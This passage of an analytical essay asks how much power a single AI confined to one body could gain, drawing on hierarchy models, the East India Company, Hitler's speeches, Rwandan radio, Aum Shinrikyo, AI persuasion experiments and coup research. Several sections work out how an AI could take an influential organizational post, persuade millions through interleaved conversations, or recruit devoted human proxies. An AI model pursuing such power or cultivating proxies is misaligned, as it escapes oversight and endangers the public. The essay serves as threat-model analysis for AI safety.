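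Let $w$ be the wage at the bottom, $b$ the ratio between a superior's pay and a subordinate's, and $v$ the value of one fully effective worker's output after the cost of materials. Profit is then

$$\Pi(L) = v\,(a s)^L - w\,s^L\left(1 + \frac{b}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \dots + \frac{b^L}{s^L}\right).$$

The sum in brackets is the payroll per worker, in units of the bottom wage. It hardly changes once there are a few layers, because there are so few senior managers. But the value per worker, $v a^L$, shrinks with every layer, so at some size it no longer covers the payroll per worker.

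Suppose that $v$ is twice the bottom wage, that each superior earns one and a half times a subordinate's pay, and that $s = 8$ and $a = 0.9$. A firm with four layers has 4,096 workers. Its output is worth about 5,375 bottom wages and its payroll is about 5,040, leaving a profit of 335. Adding a fifth layer gives it 32,768 workers, an output worth 38,698 and a payroll of 40,328, so it loses money even though it produces seven times as much.

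Control loss limits the firm because adding a layer moves every worker further from the top, not just the new ones. If $a$ were exactly 1, this firm could grow profitably forever. The result also depends heavily on $v$. If output were worth three wages instead of two, the most profitable firm would have eight layers and almost 17 million workers.

Other economists have questioned whether the limit is general. Calvo and a co-author showed that loss of control may cap a firm's size if employees know when their superiors are checking on them. If they can't tell, the height of the hierarchy sets no limit, presumably because they have to behave well all the time. Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a thesis that tests Williamson's ideas, discusses a source of loss that better supervision wouldn't remove. No manager can understand everything in a complex organization, so growth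 requires more layers, and information gets distorted between them.

Even where Williamson's limit holds, it is a limit on profit, and a ruler may not need to make a profit. A government that pays for its army by taxing millions of farmers can keep adding layers of soldiers long after a firm would have stopped, until the taxes run out or the commanders stop obeying.

### The leader's own day

A span of eight is an assumption, but studies of executives suggest it is reasonable. Porter and Nohria (2018) tracked how 27 chief executives spent their time, around the clock for 13 weeks each. The executives' assistants recorded their activities in 15-minute units, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*, and their companies averaged $13.1 billion in annual revenue.

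The executives worked 9.7 hours on an average weekday and attended 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time (Associations Now, 2018). About 61% of their work was face to face. About ten people report directly to such an executive, according to BloombergQuint. Direct reports and other senior managers together took up 55% of the executives' meeting time, while customers took up 3%. The executives spent 43% of their time on their own agenda and 36% reacting to events, according to *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* (Moore, 2018).

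The numbers come from executives who had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so they may not carry over to dictators or to politics generally. But they make it hard to believe that one person can closely supervise more than the top layer or two of a large organization. Porter and Nohria think the meetings are necessary because the executive has to give direction, win support and gather information. Everybody further down learns the leader's wishes through other people or through rules.

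An AI that never sleeps and reads quickly could probably direct far more than ten people, but the gain is limited if the rest of the hierarchy is human. Suppose the leader supervises 64 people directly and every manager below still supervises eight. The same 262,144 workers now need five layers instead of six, and with $a = 0.9$ the effective force rises from about 139,000 to about 155,000, or 11%. If every manager could supervise 64 people, three layers would be enough and the effective force would reach about 191,000. Most of the benefit therefore requires better managers at every level, and a leader confined to one body can't make up for their absence through its own intelligence.

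### A trading company with an army

The English East India Company is a common example of a small head office running a very large organization. According to History Hit, it governed around 60 million people from a building "just five windows wide" in Leadenhall Street, London, and had a private army of about 200,000 in 1803. Open's *The First Predator* adds that the head office had only 35 permanent employees.

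The story is broadly right, but several of the numbers need correcting. The figure of 35 staff refers to the East India Company about 1700, a hundred years into its history, when it had no large army. By the time it did, the office had grown. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, counts about 150 regular officers at East India House in 1784, 200 clerks in 1803 and nearly 300 staff by 1833, working under 24 directors. The building was only 70 feet wide at the front in 1784, but it was more than 300 feet deep, and the Company widened the front to 200 feet in the 1790s. London Lives' *British East India Company* puts the home establishment in 1801, including the port and the warehouses, at more than 3,670 people.

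Estimates of the army's size also differ. *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia article, gives figures for each of the Company's three regional armies. In 1763 Madras had the largest, with 9,000 men, while Bengal had 6,680 and Bombay 2,550, which makes 18,230 in all. By 1805 Bengal and Madras had 64,000 men each and Bombay had 26,500, for a total of 154,500. The History of London's *The East India Company* also gives more than 150,000 soldiers by 1806. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 by the early nineteenth century, which may refer to a later year or include troops that the other counts leave out. Even the lowest estimate for the early 1800s means more than 700 soldiers for every clerk in Leadenhall Street.

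The Company started in 1600 as a trader in textiles, spices and tea. It recruited guards for its settlements, then expanded these forces from the 1740s as its rivalry with the French spread to India. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province, from a weak Mughal emperor. Indian taxes then helped to pay for the army, which helped to conquer more territory that the Company could tax. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two thirds of the subcontinent. Its army had British officers, but most of the soldiers were Indians, known as sepoys, whom it attracted with good pay, pensions and land grants.

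The Company's chain of command resembled the arithmetic above. A sepoy battalion had ten companies, each with one Indian officer called a subedar, three jamedars below him, four naiks, three musicians and 70 sepoys, so there were 17 or 18 sepoys to each naik. The 154,500 men of 1805 would have filled about 190 such battalions, or 64 for each of the three armies. If each army's commander had eight subordinates, and each of them oversaw eight battalions, six steps led from the top of the Company to a soldier.

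London had only loose control over this army. According to The History of London, clerks wrote the orders by hand and a reply took a year to arrive. Philips shows that the office added further delays. Clerks summarized each letter from India and collected the relevant documents, and the Examiner of Indian Correspondence drafted an answer. The draft then went to the Board of Control, the government body that supervised the Company from 1784, and came back for a committee of directors to revise. The first draft rarely took less than six months, and the Board usually kept it for another three or four. The correspondence grew from 4,688 folio pages in 1793 to 11,218 in 1812, and by 1807 the office was two years behind.

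In 1829 the East India Company's directors admitted that their instructions usually reached India too late to act on, except those on general policy and personal cases. They defended the system because officials in India had to report what they did, and London's comments on past decisions served as rules for later ones. This gives less control than orders do, but it can work over long distances if the officials want to keep their jobs.

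The directors of the East India Company could not always control their officials in India. *Between Mars and Mammon*, Peers's 1995 study of the Company's armies, describes how Lord Amherst arrived as governor-general intending to cut spending, as the directors wished. Army officers and Company officials in India insisted that failing to fight might be fatal to British rule, and they pushed him into war with Burma. The war lasted from 1824 to 1826, and more than 15,000 Indian soldiers died in it. Control loss weakened the directors, as expected, but it made the Company more dangerous to the soldiers and the Burmese, because the effort that escaped London's control went into a war.

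### Whether the power belongs to the leader

Even if all of this is true, the power may have belonged to the Company and not to anyone in it. The Company's record supports this objection fairly well. Shareholders elected the directors, and the chairman held office for a year at a time. A chairman could be powerful while in office, and Philips quotes an insider who told the prime minister in 1784, "The chairman brings forward what he pleases, when he pleases". But 28 men held the chair between 1784 and 1833, and the conquests continued under nearly all of them. The governors-general in India were hardly freer. Lord William Bentinck, who succeeded Amherst, also came to economize, but Peers finds that many of his plans failed and that people who saw British rule as a military matter defeated others.

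So the Company is poor evidence that one mind can rule a subcontinent. It also fails the requirement that a case start without a strong state's backing, because the British government lent it regiments and could overrule its directors. It is better evidence that a few hundred people in an office can start and partly direct an armed force hundreds of times larger than their own group, most of whose members they will never meet.

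In other organizations, power does collect in a few people at the top. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that this happens even in parties that exist to promote democracy, and concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His main case was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which he had belonged to from 1902 to 1907. In the extracts published as *Oligarchy*, he starts from the premise that democracy is inconceivable without organization. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* explains his reasoning. The mass of members can't run a big organization from day to day, so they need full-time professionals to do it. These leaders answer to party conferences in theory, but they come to dominate the people who elected them, and the party becomes an end in itself for them.

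Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) rejects much of his theory but grants that there is "at least a tendency" for a large party's officials to dominate it. The weaker claim is enough here. Stalin, for example, exploited this tendency. He became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, which his rivals tended to regard as a clerical post, and used its influence over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their positions. He didn't create the party and would have had no power to take without it, but it did things under him that it probably would not have done under somebody else.

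A fair test is to imagine a different person in the same post. If the organization would have done much the same, the power belonged mostly to the organization, as it did for most chairmen of the East India Company. If it would have acted very differently, the leader had real power, even though that power was borrowed. By this standard, some human leaders have certainly had dangerous power, so the objection rules out only some of the examples.

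The objection may even make the one-body limit less reassuring. If organizations hold most of the power, an AI wouldn't need to build its own. It would only need a post like Stalin's in an existing one, with access to the files and a say in appointments. Companies and governments might give an AI such a post because it handles paperwork well, and none of this would require a second copy of the AI.

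### What an institution copies

Organizations can work on this scale without copying any minds because they copy other things. The simplest are written rules. A regulation reaches the lowest office in the same words that the leader approved, so it skips much of the loss that a spoken order suffers on its way through six layers. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the work follows written rules perfectly and the rest depends on orders that lose strength as before. The effective force becomes

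$$F = s^L\left(r + (1 - r)\,a^L\right).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and half the work under rules, the 262,144 workers are worth about 165,000 instead of 69,000. This estimate is too high, because nobody follows rules perfectly and no rule covers every case. But it shows why rulers write so much down, and why an AI that can write clear instructions for any situation would have an advantage as a leader, even if it ran on a single machine.

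Organizations also copy roles. The Company could raise a new battalion by filling the same list of posts, such as subedar and naik, with different people. Subedars had earlier commanded independent companies, but in a battalion each subedar's company was one of ten, and he lost authority to the European command above him. Standard roles therefore made the army easier to expand and each Indian officer less important, which suited the people in charge.

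Training copies skills, though slowly and with errors. In 1809 the Company opened a college at Addiscombe in Surrey to teach its officer cadets military subjects and Indian languages. The directors appointed about 240 cadets a year in this period, and each had to learn everything for himself. Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, argues that importing European military institutions does not by itself explain the Company's success. The Company combined these institutions with Indian military traditions and relied on Indian soldiers, animals and money. If he is right, some of the copying had happened before the Company arrived, and the Company hired people with skills it had not taught them.

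The Company could not copy good judgment, and Philips's account of the Examiner's office shows how this limited it. One man, Samuel Johnson (not the author of the dictionary), prepared the answers to India on political, revenue, judicial and military matters with the help of five clerks, until the volume of letters forced the directors to divide the work in 1804. The backlog grew under the new arrangement. In 1819, two years after Johnson's death, the directors' committee reported that nobody on the existing staff had the ability to write the dispatches. The Company had to hire outsiders, and it chose the novelist Thomas Love Peacock, a retired judge, and James Mill, who had just published a history of British India. Mill proved so much better than the others that the directors promoted him above them in 1823. An employer of digital models could have used copies of its best drafter for all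 the work.

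## Working out how many people one mind can persuade and recruit

The East India Company could pay its clerks and soldiers, but somebody who starts without money or an office has to persuade people to help. Persuasion takes several forms with different requirements. A speaker who broadcasts to millions composes the message only once, but needs copies of it and access to a transmitter, a press or a website. Talking to people one at a time uses up the persuader's hours, so reaching millions this way requires other persuaders, and an AI's obvious choice would be copies of itself. Recruiting an inner circle of a few dozen people takes months of attention and a good deal of trust, but one person can do it without copying anything. Hinton's remark that an AI could get people to invade a building it never visits could refer to any of these.

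### Hitler's speeches

Hitler is the usual example of a man who gained power through his speeches. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted a two-year ban on his public speaking, and the election of March 1933, he made 455 public appearances. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting repeat visits. His party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the speeches explain this rise.

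They treated a county as exposed if its main town lay within ten kilometers of a place where Hitler had spoken since the previous election. They paired each exposed county with an unexposed one that he had been about equally likely to visit, judging by its population, its earlier Nazi vote, its distance from an airfield and several other features. Then they compared how much the Nazi vote changed in the two. The pairing matters because the party tended to send Hitler to populous places where its vote was growing more slowly anyway.

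Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, measured as a share of all eligible voters. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had cut the campaign to six days and barely campaigned himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and spoke 21 times, up to five times a day. Hitler won over two million more votes than in the first round. Selb and Munzert credit some of that gain to his speeches, but he still lost.

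Comparing counties wouldn't detect the effect of a speech if news of it moved voters equally all over Germany. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely because most of the press was local, the Nazis' national paper sold poorly and the radio was hostile to them. They also allow that the speeches may have raised money or attracted members. Even so, their result makes it hard to believe that Hitler's oratory persuaded a third of the electorate, and they point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and a public that had lost faith in the established parties.

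His followers may have achieved more in the streets. *Going Viral* (2025), a study of voting and demonstrations in Hamburg, found that marches by Nazi supporters raised the party's average vote, although some areas turned against the party after seeing them. A march needs many people, but the leader doesn't have to be there.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

A speech in person reaches only people who come to hear it, and many of them already sympathize. Opponents who know the date and place can also respond with their own posters and leaflets. A broadcast reaches anyone with a set switched on, in every town at once, so the number of listeners no longer depends on where the speaker can travel. But the speaker needs access to a station, and whoever controls it can keep rivals off the air.

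Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used predicted signal strength to work out which areas could receive radio. Before 1933, when the Nazis were among the government's rivals, the government introduced political news that favored its own side, and Nazi support then grew more slowly in the areas with radio. The effect reversed in the campaign for the March 1933 election, after Hitler had become chancellor and the stations had begun to broadcast for him. He gained control of the stations because Hindenburg appointed him, so in this case broadcasting strengthened power he had gained in another way.

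The best-known estimate of what a government can do with radio comes from Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority organized the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in 1994. The station RTLM, founded by people close to the government, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in a more or less random pattern, so Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared how many people the courts later prosecuted for violence in villages with good and bad reception.

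He estimates that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of the roughly 509,000 who were prosecuted. Receiving another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference. The first station's broadcasts told listeners that the government wanted the killing and would not punish it, and sometimes told them where to find particular victims. They may not have changed many opinions about the Tutsi.

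Most of the effect on organized militias was indirect. RTLM added about 6,000 militia members in places with reception and about 16,000 in neighboring places. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that this fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the radio persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face in nearby villages. If so, recruiting those others took thousands of personal conversations.

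*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) questions the whole estimate. Danning points out that having reception isn't the same as listening, and that the median village had reception in only a tenth of its area. He also found that adding radio reception to the model didn't improve its predictions of violence in places he had left out of the calculation. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because random errors in measuring who listened would normally make an effect seem smaller than it was. The second is more serious, though a real effect of 10% might be too small to improve predictions much. Danning also cites a finding by Adena and colleagues that Nazi propaganda increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

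Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right and his critics are wrong, nine tenths of the participants would have taken part without RTLM. The remaining tenth is still 51,000 killers, but the estimate suggests that mass persuasion works mainly by activating people who are already inclined to act. An AI confined to one body could use radio or its modern equivalents as easily as RTLM did, provided that somebody gave it access.

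### How a founder recruits through recruits

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, shows how far personal recruitment can go. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Watanabe (2005), in *Aum Shinrikyō and Its Use of the Media*, counts six disciples that year, while Shimazono (1995), in *In the Wake of Aum*, counts about fifteen. By the autumn of 1986 he had only 35. Then he published his second book and opened branches in other cities, and membership reached 600 in February 1987, 1,300 in July and about 3,000 in 1988. In March 1995 the movement had about 10,000 members in Japan, some 1,100 of whom lived in its communes.

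Suppose that a founder recruits everybody personally and wins $c$ people a year. After $t$ years the movement has about $ct$ members, so even two recruits a week produce only 1,144 members in eleven years. If every member brings in $r$ others a year, the total is instead

$$M_t = M_0(1+r)^t.$$

Aum grew from six people to about 10,000 in eleven years, so it nearly doubled each year on average. Six people would become 12,288 in that time if they and all their recruits each recruited one person a year. Asahara couldn't have done this recruiting alone, and by the early 1990s even members found it difficult to meet him. The movement offered a personal interview with him to people who subscribed to its computer network, and almost nobody took up the offer.

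Recruits do most of the recruiting in other movements too. *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), a blog post reviewing research on recruitment, describes a 1980 article by the sociologists Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson. Every group they studied except the Hare Krishna had found more than half its members through friends and relatives, and several had found more than 90% that way. Aum's successor groups recruit in a similar way. Japan's Ministry of Justice warns that their followers befriend people in yoga classes and reveal the group's name only after any suspicion has faded.

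The formula can't hold for long, because members run out of friends who might join. Aum's membership grew about 37-fold between the autumn of 1986 and July 1987, but in Japan it grew by only about 20% a year between 1988 and 1995. Aum had also made determined enemies, including members' parents, who went to a lawyer in 1989. Aum members murdered him and his family. Asahara and 24 other members stood for parliament in 1990, campaigning in masks of his face, and all of them lost. Aum grew quickly again where people had not yet heard of it. It began work in Russia in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, and bought time on television there. Within three years it reportedly had 30,000 Russian members.

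Ten thousand members are far too few to win an election, but a much smaller group can carry out a deadly attack. A small group within Aum, including trained scientists, made the nerve gas sarin, and in March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospitals. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), the attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties with better sarin and a less crude way of spreading it. The full membership mattered mainly because it supplied money and gave Asahara more people to choose chemists from.

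### How persuasive AI is in conversation

In Aum's case, one mind persuaded people who then persuaded others. An AI that is good at persuasion might do more of it directly, and researchers have now run large experiments on how well AI models persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular side, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes.

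The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one point. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

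Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 132 members of the public, the 87 best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the average change in agreement, in points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

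| Persuader | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual did better than AI once the researchers allowed for chance. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In a separate experiment, people who had just received a £1 bonus could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

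The effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the change a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sets of experiments used different models, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes in the first few weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer. After four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving to charity.

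AI's persuasive advantage came from speed, not from having many instances, since each participant talked to a single partner. It answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI wait that long and write that little, its lead over debaters they had coached fell to zero. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. A fast enough AI on a single device would presumably have the same advantage, and a slow one would still be as persuasive as a world-class debater.

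Copies mattered more for training. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations in 2025 to train a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A single instance holding one ten-minute conversation at a time would have taken 13 months to gather that many. But it would have needed to do this only once, or it could have used conversations that someone else had already collected.

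### How many conversations one machine can hold

An instance that talks to one person at a time, around the clock, can hold 144 ten-minute conversations a day, or about 52,600 a year, which is more than any human canvasser could manage. But it would spend nearly all of that time waiting for people to read and type. In the 2026 trials, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns, each consisting of a participant's message and a reply. If the AI worked for one second on each reply, it was busy for six of those 840 seconds.

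It could use the rest to answer other people, much as a chess master plays dozens of opponents by walking from board to board. If a conversation needs $k$ replies and each takes $g$ seconds of machine time, one instance can complete

$$N = \frac{86{,}400}{k\,g}$$

conversations a day, however slowly the people type. For ten-minute conversations with six one-second replies, this means keeping 100 conversations open at once and finishing 14,400 a day.

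One second is probably optimistic, because participants noticed that delay when AI companies' data centers produced the replies, and a single device might be slower. The table therefore also includes a version with five seconds of machine time per reply. The last column compares this capacity with the demand on today's chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and the table assumes that 300 million of them have one ten-minute conversation each.

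| Way of working | Conversations a day | Conversations a year | Instances needed for 300 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at a time | 144 | 52,600 | about 298,000 |
| Interleaved, 5 seconds per reply | 2,880 | 1.05 million | about 14,900 |
| Interleaved, 1 second per reply | 14,400 | 5.26 million | about 3,000 |

A service with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs thousands of instances, even if each one interleaves its conversations perfectly. An AI limited to one body would reach at most about a three-thousandth as many people, and this reduction is the clearest benefit of the limit for persuasion. But its 5.26 million conversations a year would still exceed the total attendance at Hitler's public appearances over six years, and the AI would answer each person's own objections.

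The effect of persuasion fades, which reduces the reach further. If the AI had to talk to each person once a month to maintain it, 5.26 million conversations a year would cover only about 440,000 people. Methods such as choosing each reply from a dozen candidates would also take more machine time. At one second per candidate, that method would cut the daily total from 14,400 conversations to 1,200.

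It is uncertain whether a mortal device could interleave conversations this well. A digital model keeps its weights fixed while it talks and reads each conversation from a separate transcript, so it doesn't confuse one person with another. A device that kept learning as it talked might carry habits or information from one conversation into the next. It could avoid this by learning only at set times, but that would leave less time for conversation.

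Machine time may not be the main constraint, because the AI would also need 14,400 willing people a day. The participants in these experiments were paid to talk for about ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this is hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that platforms can check who is trying to contact their users. People come to an AI inside a popular chatbot service, but an AI that had to approach strangers would get far fewer conversations. It would probably run out of listeners long before it ran out of time, so extra copies would not help it much.

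The AI could also write something once and have other people or ordinary software distribute it. In the 2025 experiments, a fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o was about 70% as persuasive as a conversation with it, and one from GPT-4.5 about two thirds as persuasive. Since tailoring a message to each reader adds so little, the AI could use the same text for everyone. People who come across a message online will mostly ignore it, unlike the participants, who were paid to read it, but a million copies could be sent out without copying the AI.

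### People who became devoted to a chatbot

Agreeing with a policy after a ten-minute conversation is very different from joining a movement or breaking the law for its leader. The evidence on whether an AI could inspire that kind of commitment comes from a few cases, and in most of them nobody had set out to recruit anyone.

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told the police that he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika and regarded it as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years. He had tried to get a job close to the royal family before he started talking to the chatbot, so it seems to have encouraged a plan that he already had.

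Others have acted on behalf of a chatbot. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was a person, and he said he found it a lawyer because it asked for one. Google dismissed him. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some described the loss of a friend. These users had never organized before, but they got the company to restore the model for paying customers within days.

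Such devotion doesn't require many instances, since Chail was talking to one companion. The number of instances affects how many susceptible people an AI meets. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would do something dangerous for a chatbot after enough conversation. A service with 300 million users would then have about 3,000 such people. A single instance that talked to a new person every ten minutes would meet one of them about every two years, but one that interleaved 5.26 million conversations a year would meet about 50 a year. The rate is invented, and the real one could be much lower, but 50 people would be a larger inner circle than most conspiracies have had, and more than enough for an AI that wanted a few human proxies.

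The AI would need very little machine time to keep such people's attention, since 5,000 replies at one second each take less than an hour and a half. A human leader could never spend so much effort on one follower. This is probably the biggest difference between a single AI and Asahara, who had become too busy to meet his members.

Turning devoted individuals into an organization would be harder. Aum's members lived and trained together and could stop one another from leaving, whereas people attached to a chatbot mostly don't know about each other. An AI could introduce them, but each person it brought in would be one more who might go to the police.

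## Checking how far rulers depend on subordinates

People who carry out a leader's orders can also ignore them, leak them, go to the police or turn against the leader. If this risk is great enough, an AI confined to one body could be fairly safe even with a large organization behind it, since the members could always stop cooperating. The idea that rulers depend on the people they rule is centuries old. Political scientists have since counted how often subordinates bring down rulers, and Soviet history shows how one ruler prevented his subordinates from doing so.

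### One body and six thousand accomplices

In his Discourse on Voluntary Servitude, written in the mid-sixteenth century, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asks why a million people would obey one man, who is often neither brave nor strong. He tells the tyrant's subjects that their ruler "has only two eyes, only two hands, only one body", and that they lend him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. La Boétie concludes that nobody needs to fight a tyrant, because the tyrant will fall if people simply stop serving him.

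This is close to the case for the safety of a one-body AI, but La Boétie also explains why tyrants last. He thinks their guards are mostly for show, and that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. A tyrant's real protection is a chain of people who profit from him, so the hierarchy that passes down his orders also passes down rewards. Five or six people have direct access to him, six hundred profit under them, and the six hundred have six thousand of their own, whom they put in charge of provinces and money. Eventually, almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free.

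The philosopher David Hume took up the same puzzle nearly two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argues that every government rests on opinion, because the governed always have more force than their governors. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his soldiers by their opinion. The opinions Hume chiefly has in mind are that a government is useful, that it has a right to rule and that people have a right to their property. Fear can strengthen a government but can't found one, because a single man's strength "can reach but a small way" and people fear a tyrant only because they expect others to obey him.

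La Boétie's advice to refuse to serve works if everyone refuses at once. Hume's point about fear explains why it can fail otherwise, since a soldier who refuses alone may face a firing squad of men just as reluctant as he is. How strongly subordinates can check a ruler therefore depends on whether they can find out what the others will do.

### The people a ruler has to keep

A ruler's ruling coalition is the group whose support he needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues call it the winning coalition and treat its relationship with the ruler as a trade. McGovern (2016) explains the reasoning in *Dictators Who Dominate*, a dissertation on dictators who betray their allies. The ruler raises revenue and shares it with his supporters. A challenger may promise them more, but they can't tell whether he means it, while the ruler has a record of paying.

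Changing sides is also risky because a new ruler may not need the people who helped him. If a ruler needs 50 supporters and chooses them from 5,000 people, someone who defects to a challenger has only about a 1% chance of a place in the next coalition. In the basic model, rulers therefore keep their promises and stay in power forever. Real rulers do fall, which the theory explains by the money running short or supporters finding someone more competent.

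Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that dictators have to share power as well as money. Losing a command or a ministry hurts an ally more than one missed payment does, because he also loses the means to enforce later payments. No court can hold a dictator to a bargain, so his allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him. Svolik calls this the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, and distinguishes it from the problem of controlling the public.

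Svolik's data suggest that allies are the greater danger to dictators. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means, and he could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How the dictator lost power | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
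| Somebody assassinated him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts every removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. McGovern, using the same data, reports that roughly two thirds of all dictators in the period lost power unconstitutionally. Together the two figures imply that insiders removed about 45% of all dictators. The median dictator lasted three and a half years, and about one in ten lasted 20 years or more.

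Dependence on subordinates is therefore a serious check on a ruler, but a weaker check on how he treats everyone else. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *How Dictatorships Work* that dictatorships have committed nearly 85% of mass killings by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall. The rulers responsible each had only one body and needed people who could have refused. Allies who rebel are mostly protecting their own share of power, and killing outsiders may not threaten that share.

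### Why officers join coups they dislike

Removing a dictator takes several people, and those who try and fail can expect prison or death. Political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) examines how plotters make their decisions. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he describes spending 300 hours with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analyzing every attempt in the world from 1950 to 2000. He found that plotters gave little thought to the public's reaction, and that public opposition did not make a coup more likely to fail.

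Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Officers want to be on the winning side, both to survive and to avoid losing their soldiers in a hopeless fight. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth $V$ to an officer, that he gets an extra $d$ from siding with a government he prefers, and that he thinks the coup has a chance $q$ of succeeding. He joins it if

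$$qV > (1-q)V + d, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2V}.$$

If an officer opposes the coup but cares ten times as much about survival as about politics, he joins once he thinks the coup's chance of success is above 55%. An officer who supports the coup just as strongly joins at 45%. The two disagree completely about politics, but almost any strong news about who is winning will put them on the same side.

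Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, explains that Singh calls this "making a fact". Rebels seize radio stations and announce that the struggle is over. Even officers who doubt the announcement may go along with it if they think others will believe it. Jerry Rawlings took over Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed troops, partly because the government's broadcast warnings about him had made him look dangerous.

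Meetings can have the same effect. By 1978 almost all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong, but meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then he sent a general a letter criticizing the command structure. The general used it as an excuse to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 shows that force is not enough to seize power. The plotters included nearly all the senior members of the government and had surrounded Boris Yeltsin in the Russian parliament. Yeltsin's side convinced the country that troops were deserting the plotters (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack.

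According to Singh, high rank helps because generals have the connections to persuade others that a coup has already succeeded. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. They sorted plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite, which usually but not always matches rank. Attempts by elite officers succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for the 286 attempts by officers outside the elite. Coups from inside the elite tended to replace one dictatorship with another, and only coups by officers outside it made democracy more likely.

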